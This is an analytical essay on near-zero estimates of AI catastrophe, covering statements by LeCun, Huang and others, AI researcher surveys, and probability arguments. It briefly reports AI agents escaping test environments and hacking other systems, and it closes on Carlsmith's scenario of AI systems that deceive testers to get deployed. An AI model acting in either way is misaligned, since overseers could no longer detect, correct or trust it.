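# Near-zero estimates of AI catastrophe and the reasoning behind them

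## Who has put the risk near zero, and what exactly did they claim?

AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Published guesses at its probability range from zero to above 99 percent. A near-zero estimate is any stated probability below 1 percent, including exactly zero, or a verbal equivalent such as "preposterous". Prominent people who hold such views include Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for work that today's AI is based on, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Their actual claims vary much more than lists and headlines suggest.

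The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, backed him and gave a figure for the death of all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). GDN Online reported that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", which many retellings left out. He was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

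Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and denials followed quickly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told a worried television host that he did not need to worry about 2030. Huang put the risk at "0%" on CBS, and LeCun told *Fortune* that he was not worried "at all". In mid-October, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) wrote in *The death of humanity* that humanity's death "is not coming."

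### A probability of what, and by when

People in the field call a person's probability of AI catastrophe their p(doom). The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and it spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has never had an agreed definition. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, keeps a *List of p(doom) values*. The list's introduction counts as possible "doom" an AI takeover, a novel biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war caused by AI. It also warns that people often don't say what period their probability covers. SFU's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* gives much the same warning about its own chart.

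Estimates of AI risk can differ several-fold depending only on which event is being estimated. PauseAI cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which domain experts gave a 3 percent chance of an existential disaster from AI and a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, which the study defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Either figure could be reported as the experts' view of AI risk.

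The horizon matters even more. Suppose someone thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent in every year. Over n years the probability is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.4 percent over four years, 1 percent over ten and 9.5 percent over a hundred. The same person would sound like a sceptic when asked about 2030 and a worrier when asked about the century. Few people think the yearly risk is constant, though. Most of those who worry expect the danger to come from AI that does not exist yet, so they place little of the risk in the early years, and a short horizon lowers their estimate even further.

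### Huang's zero percent

Huang's 0% estimate is easy to misread if its time horizon is left out. In an interview published as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (CBS News, 2026) and quoted in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), he said, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," and then, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." "That's" refers to 2030, so the estimate covers a little over four years. The event is "the end of the world", which sounds like extinction and may or may not include a loss of human control.

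The summary line above Hong's own article shortens this to "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday, with no year. *フアンCEOは不安を否定…｢世界の終わりになる可能性は0%だ｣* (東洋経済オンライン, 2026), a Bloomberg story on the Japanese business site Toyo Keizai Online, had a headline saying that Huang completely denies the risk of human extinction from AI, also with no year. The summary of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026), on Fox Business, keeps the date, giving a 0 percent chance that AI will end the world "by 2030".

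Huang's zero covers the period through 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Huang's zero and Hubinger's 10 percent are therefore compatible if all the risk falls after 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think that, but nothing Huang said about 2030 rules it out. Huang's zero does contradict Coxon's "end of the decade", which is presumably why 2030 came up.

Huang does seem to believe something close to what the headline writers wrote. Two months earlier, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he had called the idea that AI will be the end of humanity "complete nonsense", without giving a date or a number. The headlines' undated zero combines the number he gave in September with the lack of a time horizon in his July remark. But even in September, Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to put engineering effort into safety and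 verification, which is hard to reconcile with the reading that he sees nothing to prevent.

### LeCun's successive wordings

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He has dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe for years, more strongly in some statements than in others.

On Twitter in the spring of 2023, LeCun called "preposterous" the idea that intelligent systems will "inevitably want to take over". Someone could deny that takeover is inevitable and still give it a 20 percent chance, but LeCun went further, adding that AI systems "would have to be specifically designed to do so". Around the same time he wrote that, at worst, we would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them". A blogger covering the exchange credited LeCun with the view that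 AI poses "zero threat". A reader objected that the linked tweet contained no such claim, and that "we will see the threat and stop" differs from "there is no threat". The blogger edited the line but maintained that LeCun had said as much elsewhere.

Later that year LeCun told *MIT Technology Review* that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous". AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) repeats the phrase. When *The Wall Street Journal* asked him in 2024 whether humans should be afraid, he called the idea "complete B.S.", PC Gamer reported.

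LeCun gives no number in any of these statements, yet the lists put him at "<0.01%", for instance in PrivacyTools' copy of a widely circulated table. The accompanying explanation is that AI catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The table's editors cite an April 2024 news story about another researcher's forecast of doom. It looks very much as if somebody turned LeCun's asteroid comparison into a percentage, and chose a loose one, since the actual probability depends on the size of the asteroid and the period considered.

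LeCun's comparison changed in September 2026, when Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that he called any estimate a wild guess and p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker bound than the asteroid comparison. Someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5 percent chance this century could give AI catastrophe 0.5 percent and still agree with LeCun, but 0.5 percent is fifty times the figure in the lists. He may not have changed his mind, but his two comparisons leave room for very different answers about what he thinks the probability is.

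The headline of a *Fortune* interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), merges two remarks. In the text, LeCun's "zero concerns" are about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other systems. He blamed leaky test environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". According to the article, he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. Both remarks describe how worried he is, so "zero concerns" shouldn't be read as a probability of zero.

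Eleven days later, in Seoul, LeCun gave more of his reasoning. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, for the Korean outlet iNews24, that he called AI taking over the world mere science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and rule. He also said that AI development is safer than building jets, provided that proper safety standards are in place.

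### The other zeros

The same circulated table lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0 percent. The entry cites a March 2024 *New Yorker* article by Andrew Marantz about people who fear AI, so the number comes through a journalist. In his own 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argues that the whole idea of AI catastrophe is a category error, and he gives no percentages. PrivacyTools' copy of the table also lists Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, at 0 percent, but it doesn't quote him. Later versions of the table omit Sutton. Without a direct statement from him giving that figure, the entry is weak evidence of what he thinks.

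The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is cited in these arguments as putting the risk near zero because of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In the book, he ridicules the takeover scenario and argues that it rests on the mistaken assumption that a very intelligent system must also want to dominate, but he doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

Grady Booch, a software engineer, made a more extreme comparison than LeCun's asteroid. He said AI catastrophe was about as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. The table's editors record this as "c. 0%", which is fair.

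| Speaker | Date and first source | Words | Event | Time horizon | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Spring 2023, Twitter | "preposterous" | AI that "inevitably" wants to take over | None | It would need designing that way |
| LeCun | 2023, *MIT Technology Review* | "preposterously ridiculous" | AI takeover | None | None with the phrase |
| LeCun | Listed from April 2024 | "<0.01%" (apparently inferred from the asteroid comparison) | Humanity wiped out | None | Comparison only |
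| LeCun | 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* | "complete B.S." | AI as something to fear | None | AI is dumber than a cat |
| LeCun | September 2026, Axios | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None | Comparison only |
| LeCun | 1 October 2026, Forlini | Not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity | None | Risks are overblown |
| LeCun | 12 October 2026, Seoul | Only science fiction (from Korean) | AI takeover | None | Gradual progress; weak current AI |
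| Jensen Huang | July 2026, Axios | "complete nonsense" | The end of humanity | None | Warnings are "science fiction" |
| Huang | September 2026, CBS News | "There is a 0% chance" | The end of the world | 2030 | Warnings lack grounding in "science" |
| Marc Andreessen | Listed from 2024, *The New Yorker* | "0%" (second-hand) | Undefined | None | Category error |
| Richard Sutton | Undated; first source untraced | "0%" (second-hand) | Undefined | None | None |
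| Steven Pinker | 2018, *Enlightenment Now* | Ridicule, no number | AI takeover | None | Intelligence is not a drive to dominate |
| Grady Booch | December 2023 | Like oxygen gathering in one corner of a room | Undefined | None | Comparison only |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026, own newsletter | "not going to kill all humans by 2030" | Extinction | 2030 | An "absurd" fantasy |
| Stephen Messer | October 2026, *Fortune* | "It is not coming" | The death of humanity | None | Those who warn are selling something |

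Only two of the fifteen rows have a date in the horizon column, and both say 2030.

### Zero, tiny, not soon, and ridiculous

A probability of exactly zero means the event cannot happen within the period. Few people who say "0%" in an interview have thought about it that strictly, and some may be rounding. Public replies from the other side tend to be just as vague. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) "It's not zero", and the circulated table records Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at ">0%". All three have rejected exactly zero, but they have not said whether the probability is closer to one in a billion or one in two.

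The best-specified near-zero estimate from autumn 2026 comes from the pseudonymous developer of the voice-synthesis site 15.ai, who goes by "15". In a social media post, 15 gave a probability below 1 percent that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI, and explained that humanity will always find ways to intervene. People in online arguments attribute a far lower estimate to Joshua Achiam, known for safety work at OpenAI: about one in a million that misaligned AI kills all humans by 2032. However, that wording comes from a critic's account of Achiam's view.

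Some claims are only that catastrophe will not come soon, which is compatible with almost any lifetime probability. Marcus denies that AI will cause extinction by 2030, but insists in the same piece that it has many real risks. According to TechRadar, Huang has said that nobody currently has any reasonable ability to build a "god AI", which is a claim about the present. In a 2023 public debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that the dangerous kind of AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. *Munk AI debate*, a listener's write-up, criticizes her for never saying how many years "foreseeable" meant. It gives the example of a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, which nobody would refuse to call an existential threat just because the date is far off.

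Ridicule without a number is harder to turn into an estimate. "Complete B.S." surely implies a low probability, but that could be 2 percent or one in a billion, and someone who needs a figure for a table will guess.

The cutoff between near-zero and low estimates is 1 percent, by convention. The domain experts' 3 percent and the technology journalist Casey Newton's 5 percent are both low estimates. They are well below Hubinger's figure, but neither amounts to dismissing the risk, since 5 percent is one chance in twenty. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a range on both sides of the cutoff, 0 to 10 percent, which includes Andreessen's number and the bottom of Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. Even a worried person's estimate will be below 1 percent if it covers a short enough period, so a near-zero estimate without a date should count for less than one with a date.

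### The grounds offered

People who put the risk near zero give these reasons, often several at once:

- AI will not seek power unless somebody builds that drive into it (LeCun, Pinker).
- Safety is an engineering problem, and engineers can solve it as they did for jets (LeCun, Huang).
- People would notice a dangerous system and would intervene or decline to deploy it (LeCun, 15).
- Current AI is too weak, and anything stronger will arrive late or gradually (LeCun, Mitchell, Huang).
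- The warnings rest on science fiction and on scenarios that have not materialized (Huang).
- The whole idea is a category error (Andreessen).

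## How many AI researchers answer zero?

LeCun and Sutton are prominent AI researchers, but that doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research organization that focuses on existential risk. Respondents enter a probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. In 2022, a quarter of them entered 0 percent, and almost half entered 10 percent or more.

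### The sample and the questions

Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022, the team emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023, the team added three more conferences and a journal and emailed around 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15 percent) replied.

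Two kinds of survey question address AI catastrophe. In the first, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will eventually exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, respondents directly estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has several wordings, and each respondent gets one at random. The medians below are from AI Impacts' 2022 results and its *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticisms of the method.

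| What respondents estimate | Time horizon | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | None | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control future AI | None | 10% | 10% |
| The same, from future AI advances | 100 years | Not asked | 5% |

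The third row is higher than the second, which is strange because any extinction caused by humanity's inability to control AI is also an extinction caused by AI. Different people answered each wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise or the result of a known bias, where people find a specific story more probable than the general category containing it. The gap came back in 2023 with a much larger sample, which makes noise a less likely explanation. Either way, a change of wording that should have lowered the median doubled it, so small differences between these numbers don't mean much.

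### How many zeros there are

On the five-outcome question in 2022, 25 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0 and 48 percent gave it at least 10 percent. The remaining 27 percent gave it more than 0 but less than 10 percent.

Taken literally, those zeros are much stronger claims than Huang's, which covered only the years to 2030. The survey question has no end date and assumes that machines have already surpassed human workers at everything, so a respondent can't justify a zero by saying that such AI is a long way off. "Extremely bad" also covers more than extinction, so someone who thinks AI might leave a few miserable survivors would have to answer above zero.

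But the format makes zeros easy to produce. A respondent who splits 100 percent into 30, 40, 20 and 10 has nothing left for the fifth box and may not have thought much about it. Some of the 25 percent would probably have typed a small positive number if the team had asked about extinction alone. On the other hand, some people who gave "extremely bad" 5 percent had other disasters in mind, and more of them might well have answered zero to a question about extinction only. Grace concedes that respondents' written comments mention such outcomes and that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

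The direct question asked in 2023 did not use the five boxes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the 1,321 answers to its general wording as a human baseline for chatbots' answers. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. If the fifth percentile is 0, at least about one respondent in twenty typed 0 or a number that rounds to it.

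Grace found that the 45th percentile answer across the three direct wordings combined was 5 percent, so at most 45 percent of respondents can have answered below 5 percent. The share who answered zero in 2023 therefore lies between 5 and 45 percent, and the quarter found in 2022 is in the middle of that range. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

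### Why the mean is about three times the median

The mean depends mostly on the high estimates, because probabilities can't go below zero but can go far above 5 percent. A respondent who changes their answer from 5 percent to 0 lowers the total by 5 points, while one who changes it from 5 percent to 70 percent raises the total by 65.

In the 2022 survey, the 48 percent of respondents who gave estimates of at least 10 percent must have averaged above 23 percent. The mean across all respondents was 14 percent. The zeros add nothing to that mean, and the 27 percent of respondents who answered between 0 and 10 add less than 2.7 points, so more than 11.3 points must come from the group that answered 10 or higher.

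The mean barely depends on how close to zero the sceptics' estimates are. If everyone who typed 0 had meant 0.9 percent, the mean would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If they had all meant one in a billion, it would not visibly change. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about near-zero estimates from the mean, and not much more from the median.

Answers also bunch on round numbers. Every median in the table is exactly 5 or exactly 10, and in 2023 everyone between the 45th percentile and the median answered 5. People who have only a rough sense of a probability pick a familiar number, and hardly anyone has a reason to prefer 4 or 6. The median can therefore stay at 5 for years while opinion changes. It was also 5 percent in 2016, but the lack of change is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. The share at "10 percent or more" has a similar weakness, because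 the cutoff is itself a popular answer and the share includes people who thought "8 or so" and rounded up.

### What a typed zero may mean

A typed 0, like a zero given in an interview, does not necessarily mean "impossible". The respondent may think AI catastrophe is possible but negligible, may be rounding down a figure like 0.3 percent, or may never have considered the matter and want to get to the next page. The difference matters because later evidence could raise a small probability but not a literal zero.

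Rounding is probably common. People tend to type whole numbers when asked for a percentage, so someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent would naturally enter 0 or 1. Grace writes that it would not be surprising if many of the 0 and 1 percent entries should really be tiny fractions of a percent. The data are therefore least precise around 1 percent, the line that separates near-zero estimates from low ones, and some people who typed 1 probably belong below it.

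An experiment in a 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues suggests that the format might matter much more than this. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The group's extinction probabilities were lower by a factor of almost a million. If the effect carried over to AI researchers, the 5 percent median might be an artefact of asking for percentages.

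Grace doubts that it does. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once. Rounding can turn a tiny number into 0 or 1 but not easily into 5, and anyone who thinks 5 percent answers are confused attempts at a minuscule number also has to explain the many answers of 10 and 50 percent. Grace also argues that if considering other rare events led people to lower their estimates, researchers who had thought about the subject for longer should give lower numbers, and they don't. These arguments support the median well, but they give much less support to the lowest answers, which Grace accepts may be off. Nobody can tell from a typed 0 whether the respondent meant 0.4 percent or one in a billion.

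The 2022 survey also asked about AI Impacts' summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a very capable system can produce terrible results if its goals differ even slightly from human values, and that such a system will try to keep existing and acquire resources. Four percent of respondents said this was not a real problem, and another 14 percent said it was not an important one. The team assigned questions at random, so the people who answered this question should be similar to those who estimated the risk, even where they were not the same people. If so, at least five-sixths of those who typed 0 would have agreed that the problem was real, and at least a quarter would have called it moderately important or more. Those who thought the problem was real can't have typed 0 because they saw nothing to solve. More likely they expect someone to solve it, which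 is roughly what LeCun says.

Only 11 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research less priority than it had, so more than half of those who answered zero must have wanted it to have the same priority or more. The survey defined safety research broadly, however, so some of them may have been thinking about bias or reliability.

### Do the sceptics reply?

Critics of the survey say that worried researchers are keener to take part and that dismissive ones don't bother. If either criticism is right, the true share of zeros is higher than 25 percent.

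Grace's answer to the first complaint is fairly convincing. The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. The team pays respondents $50 and sends reminders, which should bring in people with no special interest. About 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so the unconcerned were not quitting when they got to the questions about extinction. Respondents could also say how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which is a rough ceiling on the share of committed safety researchers in the sample. If the 2022 sample had the same proportion of such people and none of them answered 0, removing them all would raise the share of zeros from 25 to about 28 percent.

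The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median was again 5 percent, and people who have thought so little about superhuman machines are unlikely to have joined a survey because of them.

This doesn't answer the second complaint, since a sceptic who declines on principle has usually thought about the subject. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read through the 2023 questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. Even if that is so, about 15 percent of the people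 who looked at the questions left without answering any.

The survey may undercount zeros if many non-respondents share Dietterich's view. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve used it, out of tens of thousands, and two of them objected to what such research might lead to. Grace takes this to suggest that opinion might account for something like 10 percent of non-response, and thinks even that unlikely. If it does account for 10 percent, all of these people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share of zeros rises from 25 to 31 percent at the 2022 response rate of 17 percent. For zero to be the majority answer, about 55 percent of all non-respondents would have to choose it, more than twice the rate among respondents. The low response rate leaves a lot of room for this and nobody has ruled it out, but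 there is no evidence for it.

The team measured some differences in who replies. In 2023 women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only around a tenth of the people contacted. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher extinction estimates. Their underrepresentation is the best-documented bias among the larger groups, and it makes the survey look slightly too optimistic.

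### The 3 percent who worry most about extinction

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 4,260 usable responses in summer 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. They asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI shares human values and stays under human direction. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Because the question asked for only one worry, respondents who named something else may still take AI catastrophe seriously. One respondent, however, worried about bad actors and profit-hungry corporations and wrote of not fearing a rogue superintelligence.

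O'Donovan and colleagues chose this approach because they think AI Impacts is wrong to ask researchers for a probability. In their view, doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. This is a fair criticism of reading the median as a forecast, and Grace agrees that the answers are rough and often inconsistent.

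But the 97 percent who did not name extinction do not necessarily put its risk near zero. Someone who thinks AI-generated misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5 percent chance can reasonably name misinformation. The two surveys are compatible if a typical researcher gives catastrophe a few percent but worries more about other things. Similarly, someone can believe that AI's benefits at least balance its risks, as 87 percent did, and still give extinction a 5 percent chance, if they expect enough good in the other 95 percent of cases.

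The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, while Grace puts it at 4 percent and contrasts it with 15 percent for AI Impacts. Both figures for the O'Donovan survey are correct. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey, and the researchers analysed answers from 4,260 (4 percent). Grace's 15 percent includes anyone who entered any response, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 percent. That makes the AI Impacts response rate about twice as high, rather than nearly four times.

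### What the sceptics have considered

Sceptical researchers are sometimes accused of not engaging with the arguments, and the AI Impacts data give this charge a little support. Researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, but somewhat higher than, those from researchers who had thought less. If familiarity showed the worry to be silly, their estimates should have been lower. However, people who are already worried may read more about the subject, so the pattern doesn't show that reading makes people worried. The survey also measured thought rather than reading, and someone can think a great deal about AI without reading a paper on safety.

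Doubt about current technology is a more common reason for scepticism. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). A researcher with that view could give a very low estimate for the next 100 years. But that view doesn't explain the zeros of 2022, which came from people who had already assumed that machines would outperform humans at everything.

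*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They could want this because of worries about jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many reject near-zero estimates. It does make it harder to present the field as broadly unconcerned.

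### A large minority

Many AI researchers share LeCun's near-zero estimate, though they are a minority. About one in four respondents gave such an estimate in 2022, and a generous allowance for sceptics who did not respond raises the share to nearly one in three. Researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more outnumbered those at zero by almost two to one, and citing "the experts" for a probability of zero leaves out most of them.

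## How much must one know to justify a probability near zero?

The quarter of researchers who answered zero could be right even though most of their colleagues disagree. But a tiny probability takes more knowledge to justify than a moderate one. Fairly simple arithmetic, which doesn't depend on what one believes about AI, shows how much more.

### Why no evidence can move a zero

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

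P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. If P(H) is 0, the answer is 0 for every possible E. Let H be that AI permanently takes control from humans, and let E be the news that an AI system has copied itself onto thousands of computers and is defeating every attempt to remove it. Someone who started at exactly zero must still say zero. The only way out is to admit that the first number was a mistake and pick another.

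Cromwell's rule in statistics is to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to matters that logic alone can settle. Andreessen might reply that AI catastrophe is such a matter, since he thinks the idea is a category error. But he would then have to be certain that he has the categories right, which is an ordinary belief that could be wrong.

Evidence can change a small probability if it is above zero, and the size of the change is easiest to see in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, 1 percent is 1 to 99, and 0.01 percent is 1 to 9,999. Going from 50 percent to 1 percent divides the odds by 99, and going from 1 percent to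 0.01 percent divides them by 101. The second step takes about as much evidence as the first, even though it changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

Suppose someone starts at 50 percent and then finds independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't. Two pieces bring the estimate down to about 1 percent, four to about 0.01 percent, and six to about one in a million. A sceptic may start much lower, for instance because earlier predictions of doom failed, but would then need to justify that starting point.

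### The chance that the argument is wrong

Most people who give a near-zero estimate have an argument for it, such as LeCun's that AI would want to take over only if somebody designed it to. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that the number at the end of such an argument is not the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, X can happen in two ways, and the total is

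P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term can't be negative, so P(X) is at least P(X|not A) × P(not A), however good the argument looks.

An argument might put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 5 percent if it does, which was the median answer in Grace's surveys. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent, which is nearly all of the total risk. That total is about 500 times the argument's own figure. For it to fall below 0.01 percent, the chance of a flaw would have to be under 0.2 percent.

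The result depends heavily on the fallback, the risk a person would estimate if the argument turned out to be wrong. The table assumes that the risk is negligible if the argument is right.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Chance of a flaw must be below, for a total under 1% | Chance of a flaw must be below, for a total under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1% | No real limit | 1% |
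| 0.1% | No limit | 10% |

Suppose someone has an argument that rules out catastrophe, but would put the risk at 5 percent if that argument were wrong. Their overall estimate can be below 1 percent even if the argument has a one in six chance of being wrong. That standard is demanding, but people often meet it. For an estimate below 0.01 percent, the argument's chance of being wrong must be less than one in 500.

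Published science gives some idea of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing in which journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top-tier journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is higher. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. An argument about machines not yet built is unlikely to be more reliable than a typical paper in a medical journal.

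Even physicists struggle to support extremely small probabilities. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, said in a talk at Oxford that the probability of it causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well be right, but nobody can be sure enough of that to justify so small a number.

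A flaw in the safety argument for an older collider at Brookhaven went unnoticed until the machine had been running for five years. Before it opened, physicists calculated that the risk of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their calculation took around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and a sceptic about AI can reasonably say that the risk of catastrophe is low even if their own argument fails.

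If an argument for a near-zero estimate fails, whether the risk is still low depends on which argument it was. If LeCun is wrong about design, AI systems sometimes acquire a drive for power that nobody gave them. An estimate of 0.1 percent would then be odd, unless something else reliably stops such systems.

Allowing for possible flaws in an argument should raise an estimate of one in a million, even though a flaw could also have overstated the risk, because an estimate that low has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. By the same reasoning, a 99.9 percent estimate of doom should be lowered. Ord and colleagues also apply this point to their own method. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that it was wrong, a report's figure of one in a billion should still rise about a hundredfold.

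Tiny probabilities can still be justified. Lottery organisers know the odds of a winning ticket almost exactly because they built the mechanism and can count the combinations. Where nobody can count, the usual remedy is to add a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The published safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has three such arguments, and a critic has to defeat all of them. The first is that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. The second is that if they don't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. The third is that if they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, old dense stars still exist, and fast-growing black holes would have swallowed them long ago.

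### Barriers that fail together

Sceptics about AI can use the same strategy, and it is their best way to justify a very small probability. Suppose that three things protect humanity: AI systems don't seek power, engineers can control the ones that do, and people shut down any that escape control. If each barrier has a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05³, which is 0.0125 percent or one in 8,000. No step requires more than 95 percent confidence, yet the result is close to LeCun's figure in the lists. Even if one of the barriers didn't exist, the risk would be only 0.25 percent.

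The weak point is the assumption that the three barriers fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance of a single cause that defeats all three at once, the total can't be below 1 percent, which is 80 times the original answer. Strengthening each barrier doesn't help unless it also makes that common cause less likely. A sceptic who wants to stay near 0.01 percent must therefore be almost certain that no such cause exists.

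Deception could defeat several safeguards at once. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes systems that understand what their testers are looking for and behave well in order to be deployed. Their developers would see no sign of power-seeking, believe that their safety engineering had worked, and have no reason to shut the systems down. Haste could also weaken several safeguards together, because a company racing its competitors may cut back on every safeguard that takes time or reduces performance.

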